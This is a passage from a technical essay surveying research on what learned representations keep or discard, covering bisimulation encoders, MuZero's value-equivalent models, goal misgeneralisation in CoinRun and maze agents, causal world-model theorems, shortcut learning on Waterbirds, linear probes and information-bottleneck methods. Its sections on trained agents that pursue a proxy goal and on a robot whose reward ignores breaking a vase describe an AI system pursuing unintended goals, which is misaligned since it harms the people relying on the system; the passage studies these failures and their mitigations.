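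average d = c_R / (1 − c_T) × average |r_i − r_j|,

where c_R and c_T are the weights on present reward and on the future. A robot that earns a reward only at a distant goal gets nothing but zeros early on. The right-hand side is then zero, so every state should get the same code, and the encoder erases even the information the robot needs to find the goal. Codes can also fail by exploding. If the predicted next codes keep landing outside the range of the present ones, the target distances grow, the codes spread to match them, and the process feeds itself.

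In a pole-balancing task, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong shrank the range of angles that earn a reward to 1% of its usual width. DBC's codes exploded in size and it failed. Plain SAC solved the task, but it also failed once they added irrelevant noise to the input. Their repaired version of DBC caps the length of the codes and gives the agent a bonus for reaching states it predicts badly. It can also learn to predict each action from the codes before and after it. Predicting actions preserves information about what the agent controls, but the codes can still leave out the vase, because the robot's own change of position is usually enough to identify the action. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding information which seems unrelated to the task may lead to "unsafe decisions in unseen scenarios".

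The bisimulation loss may not contribute much even where rewards are plentiful. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared DBC and four related methods with SAC and DeepMDP on 370 combinations of task and distraction. DBC consistently did worst, while SAC and DeepMDP, which earlier papers had often overlooked, did well. Greyscale videos, the usual background in this line of research since DBC, were not much harder than no background.

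Luo and colleagues also measured directly whether an encoder had filtered out the distraction. For each observation they computed Pos, the average distance from its code to the codes of observations with the same robot state but different noise, and Neg, the average distance to the codes of randomly chosen observations. The score is

(Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos),

and a perfect filter gets 1. To find out what the bisimulation-style loss does by itself, they trained a separate encoder on that loss alone. It removed some of the noise, but less than an encoder trained only to predict its own next code, and combining the two losses generally brought no improvement. A routine rescaling step called layer normalisation often made more difference. On a noisy running task it raised DeepMDP from 348 to 776 points out of 1,000 and DBC from 24 to 343.

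These results are evidence against reading the theorem about causal ancestors as a description of real networks, though not against reward-trained encoders in general, since SAC's encoder also learns from reward and DeepMDP's partly does. An encoder that filters noise this imperfectly may well keep traces of a vase. The retest can't show whether it does, because all its distractions, like the clouds in the delivery example, changed by themselves, whatever the robot did. A vase that the robot can break isn't noise under Luo and colleagues' definition.

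### MuZero, a planner that never predicts an image

An encoder has to support the actions an agent takes, but a planner also has to predict what would follow from actions the agent has never tried, so missing information might hurt a planner more. The best-known planner with a reward-trained model is MuZero, which matched its predecessor AlphaZero's superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi and set records on Atari games. One network turns the current observation into a code. A second takes a code and an imagined action and returns the next code and a reward. A third takes each code and returns a value, which estimates future reward, and a policy prior, which estimates which actions are worth considering. Before the agent moves, a tree search uses this model to try out sequences of actions. In training, MuZero runs the model several steps forward and corrects its rewards, values and policies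 against what later happened and what the search recommended, without requiring it to predict what the agent will see.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, work out when such a model is good enough. For a policy π, write T_π v(s) for the expected reward of the next step plus γ times v at the state that follows, where v is any function that assigns numbers to states. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if T_π v comes out the same in both for every policy and function in the sets. If the sets contain all policies and all functions, only a perfect model passes. Proper value equivalence asks for less, namely that

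ṽ_π = v_π for every policy π in the set,

so that the model gives each policy its correct long-run value. Many models can pass this test even for the set of all policies, and the best policy in any of them is also best in the real environment.

Suppose the state has two parts, x and y, and no policy's value depends on y. The model can then predict any behaviour for y. Grimm and colleagues suggest the background of an image as an example of y, and the vase is another if the reward omits it. The delivery robot could then make plans that are perfect by the measure of its reward, even with a model in which vases survive every collision.

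The guarantee needs correct values for every deterministic policy. If even one is left out, it could be the only optimal policy, and the model may get its value wrong. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, training MuZero lowers an upper bound on its error in proper value equivalence. But MuZero learns from its own past play, which covers only a few of the possible policies.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts reward. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (the pole-balancing task), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three were deterministic, so the researchers could compare the model's predicted reward for any sequence of actions with the true one. Errors grew with the length of the sequence, even when the agent followed its own policy. The researchers also ranked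 every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. Errors were larger for less likely sequences, and this pattern seemed to sharpen as training went on. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were also badly wrong about the better policies that the same agent would learn later. This limits planning, because a search won't find a good plan if the model scores it as bad.

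In a second set of experiments, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the search depended on the model's predictions. Without the policy prior, search partly worked in Cart Pole, though far less well than the same search using the true game. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, planning improved slightly on the prior's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but never did so in Breakout. The prior seems to help partly by keeping the search among familiar moves, where the model is accurate.

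The experiments don't show whether MuZero is wrong about action sequences it is unlikely to choose because it discarded what its usual play did not need, or because its training data seldom contain them. A model that could reconstruct every pixel might be just as wrong about those sequences. He and colleagues did not run the same tests on any model trained on reconstruction. They leave that to future work, and guess that richer training targets would help when data are scarce.

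### Adding the picture back

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) had made a closer comparison two years earlier, training MuZero both in its usual form and with an extra loss for reconstructing the image. It tested the agents on unseen levels of the 16 Procgen games, with scores scaled so that 1 is the maximum. It also tested them on simulated robot arm tasks whose reward functions they had never trained on, after they had learned either 10 or 45 other tasks.

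| Test | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procgen, unseen levels | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Robot arm, new tasks after 10 others | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| The same, with further training on the new tasks | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| Robot arm, new tasks after 45 others | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| The same, with further training on the new tasks | 76.7% | 81.7% |

Reconstruction helped when the scenery and layout changed. Two other added losses, which apply to future codes and do not reconstruct pixels, helped more, bringing the Procgen score to 0.63 and 0.64. So the gain came from learning to predict more than reward, and did not require retaining the whole image. The extra learning signal hardly helped with only 10 training levels, but helped a lot with 100 or more. This fits poorly with the guess that richer targets matter most when data are scarce, although having few levels is not quite the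 same as having little data.

Anand and colleagues also trained a decoder to redraw the screen from plain MuZero's codes, without letting the decoder's errors alter the codes, to see what the model had dropped. In the game Chaser, the code held the character's precise position at the current step, but the model had lost it five steps into an imagined future. When trained with the reconstruction loss, the model could follow the character. The character's position is a cause of reward, so MuZero was losing variables it needed as well as variables it could ignore. Value equivalence permits a model to omit a vase, but MuZero lost the character's position because it failed to learn enough from reward.

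Models trained to reconstruct images can also miss objects. The usual loss averages the error over all pixels, so a decoder can achieve a low loss by drawing the easy parts of an image and skipping the hard ones. Anand and colleagues added a penalty on the pixel with the largest error for this reason. An ordinary reconstruction model might omit a vase that covers a few dozen pixels, even though nobody decided the vase was irrelevant.

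The extra loss made little difference on new reward functions. Success rates after further training look slightly better with it, but Anand and colleagues found no benefit when they measured performance over the whole of that training. They suggest several causes for the weak transfer: the data favour the old tasks, the model over-represents features that mattered for them, and the agent still has to discover the new reward. Only the over-representation concerns compression. If it were the main obstacle, the extra loss should have helped more than it did, because it makes the model keep more of the image.

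Other studies disagree on whether reconstruction improves performance. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites an earlier study in which adding reconstruction to MuZero left performance roughly unchanged. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the performance of DreamerV3, a world-model agent, depends mostly on the reconstruction loss. Dreamer agents learn their policies entirely from imagined experience, which may make them depend more on a detailed model.

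The best evidence on data coverage comes from *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers trained models on expert demonstrations of one goal and tested them on another that needed only familiar positions and actions, in unfamiliar combinations. In one pair of tasks, a model trained on demonstrations of an agent pushing a block, then had to help the agent steer around it. In the demonstrations, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so a model can learn to predict this movement regardless of the action it receives as input. Nam and colleagues confirmed that the models responded less to changes in action in situations where the experts had behaved most uniformly.

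All the model families they tested had trouble with the new goals, including two models that generate images. To test prediction without an encoder, the researchers gave some predictors the true state of the world. Planning with these predictors worked as well as before or better on new tasks without object contact, but got worse on every new task with contact, where prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. Poor coverage can therefore produce the pattern in MuZero even without compression. Encoders also did some harm of their own. In a task of moving between two rooms, the image-based models planned worse on new routes even though their prediction errors fell, while the predictors with the true state held steady. The image-based models did not learn from reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse a model like MuZero's would have done.

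Predicting the full image can also hurt performance on new tasks. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026) studies robots that first generate images of how a task should unfold and then infer the movements from them. On unseen tasks, movements inferred from recorded images worked almost as well as replayed demonstrations, but those inferred from generated images mostly failed, because the generator used its capacity on the background and drew the gripper and its contact with objects inaccurately. With a new loss that penalised generated images implying the wrong movements, success rose from near zero to 47.0%. That loss does not penalise errors in drawing a vase at the edge of the scene unless the vase changes how the robot should move.

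## Game agents that ignored the coin

Training can produce an agent that ignores the object its reward depends on when something else in the training data predicts the reward equally well. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collect examples of such shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. One classifier recognised cows partly by the grass around them. A pneumonia detector learned to tell hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token on the X-ray, and based its guesses on how common pneumonia was at each one.

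They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of this kind but did no better than chance when the objects changed places. Shape, size and position each perfectly separated stars from moons in the training pictures, so nothing in the data favoured shape, the rule most people would use.

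### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the same kind of failure in an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After training the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

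Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

The failure rate is hard to measure because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues scored their levels differently and used an invisible coin to estimate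 accidental hits. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than accidental hits alone would predict, even when training had always put it at the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more reliably when it was placed at random in just 2% of training levels, and larger shares helped further. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere. A maze game needed more variety. A mouse that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position in training varied over quite a large region.

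### Redundant but not irrelevant

The coin differs from the vase in the delivery robot's corridor, because the reward did depend on it. Write C for the coin's position and E for the position of the end of the level. In training the two were the same, so

H(C|E) = 0,

and an agent that knew where the level ended would learn nothing more from the coin. How much information is relevant depends on how often each state occurs. In the training levels, running to the end earned as much as seeking the coin, so a policy could ignore the coin at no cost.

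Randomising the coin's position in some levels changes this. Suppose the coin has 16 possible places and its position is random in 2% of levels. H(C|E) is then about 0.21 bits. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in 41% of the random levels, as in the replication by Armstrong and colleagues, it loses at most 0.02 × 0.41 × 10, or about 0.08 points per level. An agent penalised more than about 0.4 points per bit would do better to leave out at least some of the information about the coin's position, even though its reward now depends on it.

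Compression alone doesn't explain why the agents tracked the end of the level instead of the coin. Tracking either would have been sufficient in training, and Langosco and colleagues did not penalize their agents for using more information. What the agents tracked depended on what the network learned most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to be more likely to learn goals that use simpler features or give more frequent feedback. An exact bisimulation over all possible levels would keep the coin because it affects reward, but a real encoder learns only from the states it is trained on.

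Colour and shape can compete in the same way. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested 108 maze agents, each trained to reach one coloured shape or two in succession, on 276 pairs of objects. Shape generally mattered more than colour, unlike in the gem experiment, so neither preference seems to be a general rule.

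The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a score to each object for each agent, and the scores predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. The choices also depended on training order. If the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agent put much less value on the second goal's other feature than it otherwise would have, because an agent gains little from learning another cue once one already predicts the reward.

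### Whether the agents saw the goal

An agent that runs past a coin may have failed to represent it, or may have represented it without acting on it. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. Its estimates rose at the end of the level, but a coin didn't discernibly change them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest value just before the wall. Apparently the policy had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall. Both get their input from a shared image network, and these tests don't show whether that network had kept the coin's position.

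Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese had always been in the top right 5-by-5 region. They placed it elsewhere and tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the top right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model based on three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even when the walking distance was held constant, so the agent seems to have been more likely to pursue cheese that looked close.

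The researchers examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In 11 of them, the high values followed the cheese around the maze. To test whether the agent used these 11 channels, the researchers replaced the values in them with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, though other information in them also has some effect.

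Editing a single number, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. The edit didn't work for every location, and moving the real cheese worked better, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese's position in parts the researchers did not find. In another test, they recorded how the network's activity changed when cheese was present, then subtracted that change, which made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese.

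This network still represented the cheese's position, probably even in mazes where the agent went to the corner. But training had made that information useful. The cheese could be anywhere in a 5-by-5 region, so knowing where the corner was did not tell the agent exactly where to go. In CoinRun training, the coin was at the end of the level, so the agents could reach it just by going there. The maze result therefore shows that an agent can represent a goal without pursuing it, but it doesn't show whether the CoinRun agents represented the coin.

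### What coping with many shifts requires

If 2% of levels can make an agent attend to a coin, a broader range of conditions might make it keep everything that matters. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agent makes one decision from some observations and receives a utility, which serves as its reward. A local shift changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable, such as fixing its value or moving it a set distance. A mixture applies different local shifts with given probabilities.

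Their theorem states that the best policies for all such mixtures determine the causal graph and the joint probability distribution of all ancestors of utility. It has several conditions:

- The agent knows which shift has occurred. Coping with unknown shifts is harder, so it requires at least as much knowledge.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The decision does not affect utility by changing the environment first.
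- The numbers are not finely tuned. For example, the theorem can fail if a variable changes only the spread of another and never its average effect on utility.

A second theorem covers agents whose utility falls short of the best possible by up to δ. For small δ, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.

The proof looks for mixtures at which the best decision changes. Take the blind delivery robot with the corrected reward, where breaking a vase costs 1 and the detour costs 0.2. A vase is normally there with probability p, which an onlooker wants to find out. Now someone puts a vase in the corridor with probability q and otherwise leaves the corridor alone. The short route costs q + (1 − q)p on average, so the robot should switch to the detour when

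q + (1 − q)p = 0.2.

If the robot switches at q = 0.11, the onlooker can work out that p is about 0.1. A robot that always switches at the right point must have that information in its policy.

With the original reward, which omits the vase, the robot takes the short corridor whatever the value of q, so its behaviour contains no information about p. The theorem therefore doesn't cover pure side effects. An agent can cope perfectly with every shift, as measured by its reward, and know nothing about vases. The theorem's third condition already requires that nothing the agent changes is an ancestor of utility. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes that condition and extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves tools around a factory. The extended result still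 gives no reason to expect the agent to know about the vase, because a variable that never affects utility can't change which action is best.

### What reaching many goals requires

An agent that has to pursue many different goals may need to know about vases after all, because one of the goals might concern them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal and tries to reach it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the policy alone then determines an estimate P̂ with

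|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent two incompatible sequences and seeing which it attempts. Its choice shows which one it is more likely to complete, and enough such choices determine the probability.

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 for an event with a 50% probability and 0.02 for one with a 1% probability, which is twice the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the standard and still treat a 1% risk of breaking a vase as zero. Richens and colleagues point out that agents need not learn such rare transitions unless they succeed more often or pursue longer goals. An agent whose goals cover only the immediate result of its next action needs no such model.

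The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent observes it fully, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption fails if a vase breaks and nobody can replace it, so the proof does not cover irreversible side effects. Full observation rules out variables the agent can't sense, but a follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of the state.

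Real agents are also better at some goals than others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) therefore bounds the error for one transition at a time, using the agent's performance on goals built around that transition. If a robot is good at reaching rooms, this method could provide a guarantee for its knowledge of corridors but not of vases.

An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue many goals than to adapt to many distribution shifts. If two variables always change together, the agent can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know the causal direction if someone may intervene on one of them. Richens and colleagues also prove only that the policy contains a model of the world, not that the agent uses it to plan. So an agent that could protect a vase on request may still break it when its goal doesn't mention vases.

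### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Training on every possible shift or goal is impossible, so some researchers try to find the levels that matter most. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, start from the regret of a policy π in a level θ,

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return. Ordinary training raises the average return over a fixed set of levels. Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest, with an adversary choosing the levels. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary can raise its regret by moving the coin away from the end.

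Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about each kind of training. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels separates the true goal from a substitute such as "go to the corner". If ordinary training gets within ε of the best average return and α is no larger than ε, it may produce a policy that pursues the substitute perfectly. By contrast, a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret loses at most ε on any mixture of the available levels.

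The experiments used three maze games, with α ranging from 0.001% to 10%. In two of them, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until α reached about 10%, whereas 2% had been enough in CoinRun. In the third game, 1% was enough. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method produced agents with the right goal at 1%. The strongest method, which edits old levels to make new ones and was given the exact best return for each level, succeeded in all three games at every α above zero.

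Exact returns are rarely available outside such small games. When the same method had to estimate them, it did worse than ordinary training in a game about collecting keys to open chests. The adversary also has to be able to find or create levels that separate the two goals, and the reward has to be right in those levels. If the reward omits the vase, the method won't train the agent to avoid breaking it, because breaking it causes no regret and the adversary isn't rewarded for putting vases in the agent's way.

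Armstrong and colleagues try to correct an agent's goal after conditions have changed. Their method belongs to Aligned AI, a company where some of them work. The agent first explores 50 levels with moved coins but without rewards. The method then produces two guesses at the true goal, and a person picks the right one from a pair of pictures. After further training on the chosen guess, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two guesses, with no human choice, collected it in 65.42%.

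## Bird classifiers and whether ignored features are erased or only unused

The maze-running network represented the cheese's location even when it ran to the corner, but the CoinRun experiments didn't show whether those agents represented the coin. It is easier to test whether an image classifier still represents a feature it ignores, because its last layer usually takes a weighted sum of the features computed before it. Changing those weights can make the classifier rely more on a feature it had underweighted, but can't restore one that the network has erased.

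The standard dataset for this test is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds against a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

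Two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of P(correct answer | g).

A classifier that looked only at the background would average 95% accuracy but score zero in its worst group. The test set splits each bird type equally between land and water backgrounds so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. Sagawa and colleagues' network, trained to minimise average error, scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group, so it evidently used both the bird and the background.

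### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. They then replaced its last layer and trained only the new one, using a small set with equally many pictures from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group, reached 91.4% and needs a group label for every training picture. Retraining the last layer also raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% in a hair colour classifier that had used gender as a shortcut.

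In a second test, they left the trained networks alone and replaced the backgrounds in the test pictures with plain grey.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, usual backgrounds | Worst accuracy, grey background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
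| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of birds in the wrong place, but it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained only on images with grey backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned the bird's features and that the last layer gave the background too much weight.

However, the bird networks started with weights learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so some of their knowledge of birds may have come from there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on "Dominoes", pictures with an easy image on top (a handwritten 0 or 1) and a harder one below (another digit, an item of clothing, or a vehicle). When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied on the top half and got 0% in the worst group.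 A new last layer could still recover the bottom half well for digits and clothing, but not as well for vehicles. When the halves disagreed in just 1% of training pictures, a new last layer recovered all three almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

Retraining only the last layer doesn't always correct which features a network uses. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture, and one such network followed shape in only 21.4% of pictures where the two conflicted. Retraining its last layer on pictures without the usual textures raised that to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%.

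### What a linear probe can establish

A retrained last layer is an example of a linear probe. To test for a variable V, a researcher freezes the network, takes its representation z for many inputs, and fits a simple classifier,

P(V = 1 | z) = σ(w·z + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If V is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the probe is wrong a fraction ε of the time, then

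I(V;Z) ≥ 1 − H(ε),

where H(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. A worst-group accuracy of 92.9% means that the probe errs at most 7.1% of the time on a set with equal numbers from all four groups. The representation therefore holds at least 0.63 of the one bit that identifies the bird type. On such a set the background carries no information about the bird type, so this information must come from the bird.

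A failed probe doesn't set an upper limit on what a network stores, because the network may store the variable in a form that a weighted sum can't read. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes this warning about its own probes of 14 image encoders. The probes read an average over each picture, so a score near chance shows that those probes recovered little of the information, which may still be present.

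A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the variable either. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), a network learned to classify clothing in pictures with random colours. A probe could read the colour from its activations, though colour was irrelevant to the task. Probes even work on untrained networks, so a good score doesn't show that the network learned anything about the variable during training.

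Testing whether a model uses a feature requires an intervention, such as swapping activations between mazes. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on building sites, therefore tests for use separately from whether a probe can detect the feature. To guard against a probe that succeeds by memorising scenes, the study keeps both images of each matched pair in the same data split, so no test scene appears in training.

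### Features that training suppresses

Waterbirds tests whether a network keeps a feature that determines the right answer, but the vase in the delivery robot's corridor had no bearing on reward. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested both kinds of feature in *What shapes feature representations?* They generated pictures in which ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours varied independently. They trained networks to name the shape, texture or colour, and probed them for the other two.

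Even before training, a probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of one network, and shape and texture better than chance. Training made the target feature easier to read and the other two harder to read than in the untrained network, though probes still beat chance. Training therefore removed some, but not all, of the information about irrelevant features that the network would have passed along with random weights. The features were also harder to read in later layers, so whether ignored features are erased or only unused depends on which layer is probed.

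A relevant feature can also become harder to read from a network if another feature makes it redundant. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour remained almost perfectly readable, while shape became harder to read in some layers than it was before training. When shape and texture were the redundant pair, training favoured shape. In both cases, the favoured feature was the one that had been easier to read from the untrained network.

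Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature over a more reliable one, using strings of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was a weighted sum of the first 16 digits. The hard feature was an exclusive-or (a rule that compares digits instead of adding them up) computed on the other 16, and it predicted the label 90% of the time. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature predicted the label only 80% of the time. Probes could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Yet probes could recover single digits from either half with about 80% accuracy even when that half did not predict the label, so the network had kept much of the information about individual digits but not the hard feature computed from them.

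Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call the preference for easy features simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, they measure a feature's complexity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. One of their datasets stacks a handwritten 0 on a picture of a car, and a 1 on a picture of a truck. Several standard networks learned to use only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles among the test pictures did not change how well the networks ranked the pictures, while shuffling the digits lowered their performance to chance. The vehicles were learnable, since a network trained on them alone scored 95.4%.

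Even with 249 complex features and one simple one, all perfectly predictive, a network used only the simple one. In another experiment, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right. The networks relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%, though without it they reached 100%.

These shuffling tests measure whether a network uses a feature, so they don't show whether an unused feature has been erased. Kirichenko and colleagues ran probes on the same kind of data and found that the network often still represented the harder half. Hermann and Lampinen compared how easily each feature could be read from trained and untrained networks. The two sets of results are compatible because training can make a feature harder to read and still leave enough of it for a new last layer to use. The loss is worst when the shortcut never fails in training and is far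 easier to learn than the alternative.

### When compression helps and when it keeps the shortcut

A network with less capacity might drop the background, because the bird is enough to answer correctly, or drop the bird, because the background is easier to read. Sagawa and colleagues tried a strong penalty on large weights, which limits what a network can fit but doesn't directly penalise information. With ordinary training, the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%. The network could no longer fit every training picture, and it failed on the rare ones. With group DRO, the same kind of penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6%.

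In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) add an explicit compression penalty to invariant risk minimisation. Invariant risk minimisation takes training data from several environments and looks for a representation on which the same classifier is best in all of them. If the background matches the bird 95% of the time in one country and 80% in another, the best weight for the background differs, so the method should reject the background. As *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses, this works only if the shortcut's reliability varies between environments.

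Invariance training can still fail when the bird alone determines the label. Let b be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and let g be 1 for a water background and 0 for land. A classifier that answers "waterbird" whenever b + 0.5g exceeds 0.75 is right for all four combinations. No classifier can do better in any training environment, so this one passes the invariance test even though it uses the background. But if a new environment has brighter water that registers as g = 2, every landbird in front of it scores 1 and is misclassified.

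Compression solves this case because the smallest code that makes no errors keeps the bird (b) and drops the background (g). If b and g agree 90% of the time, a code containing both takes about 1.47 bits and a code containing only b takes 1 bit. A code containing only g also takes 1 bit but makes errors.

Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers, under these conditions:

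- The input is an invertible linear mixture of stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, and spurious ones.
- A linear rule on the stable features sets the label, apart from random errors that occur at the same rate everywhere, below one half.
- The stable features are bounded, leave a gap on both sides of the rule's dividing line, and never take values in a new environment that were absent from training.
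- In training, the spurious features are a linear function of the stable ones plus bounded, continuous noise with mean zero.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that any exact solution that minimizes error first and entropy second works in every new environment, however far the spurious features shift. Ordinary training and invariance training without compression both fail. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee success if the stable features can take new values.

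The same pressure can pick the wrong feature when the right one takes more bits. Adapting another of their examples, suppose a bird has two markings, each present half the time, and counts as a waterbird if exactly one is present. Labelling mistakes make this rule wrong 10% of the time. The background disagrees with the label 4% of the time in one training environment and 20% in another, or 12% on average. An encoder that selects features can pass on both markings, at a cost of 2 bits and a 10% error rate, or the background, at a cost of 1 bit and a 12% error rate. With a charge of λ per bit, the background wins if

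0.12 + λ < 0.10 + 2λ,

that is, if λ is above 0.02. In a new place where the background disagrees with the label 90% of the time, the compressed classifier is wrong 90% of the time, while the markings would still have given 10%. An invariance penalty could prevent this, because the background's reliability differs between the two training environments and the markings' doesn't. The example also depends on an encoder that can't combine features. One that could pass on only whether the markings differ would need a single bit, and the background would lose its price advantage. In the version that Ahuja and colleagues give, the background is also the more accurate feature in training, so even that encoder would choose it.

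Their experiments show how far practice can fall short of the theorem. On a test where the stable features determine the label, with three training environments, ordinary training had an error rate of 42% and invariance training 45%. Adding the compression penalty to either brought the error to zero. With six environments, ordinary training plus compression still had an error of only 2%, but the combination of invariance and compression had 43%. The theorem describes exact solutions, whereas the experiments minimise

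Σ over environments e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² + γ Var(Φ) ].

R_e is the loss in environment e, and Φ is the network's output. The middle term measures how much rescaling that output by w would change the loss, and the variance is a proxy for entropy. Ahuja and colleagues attribute a similar shortfall on another dataset to poor tuning.

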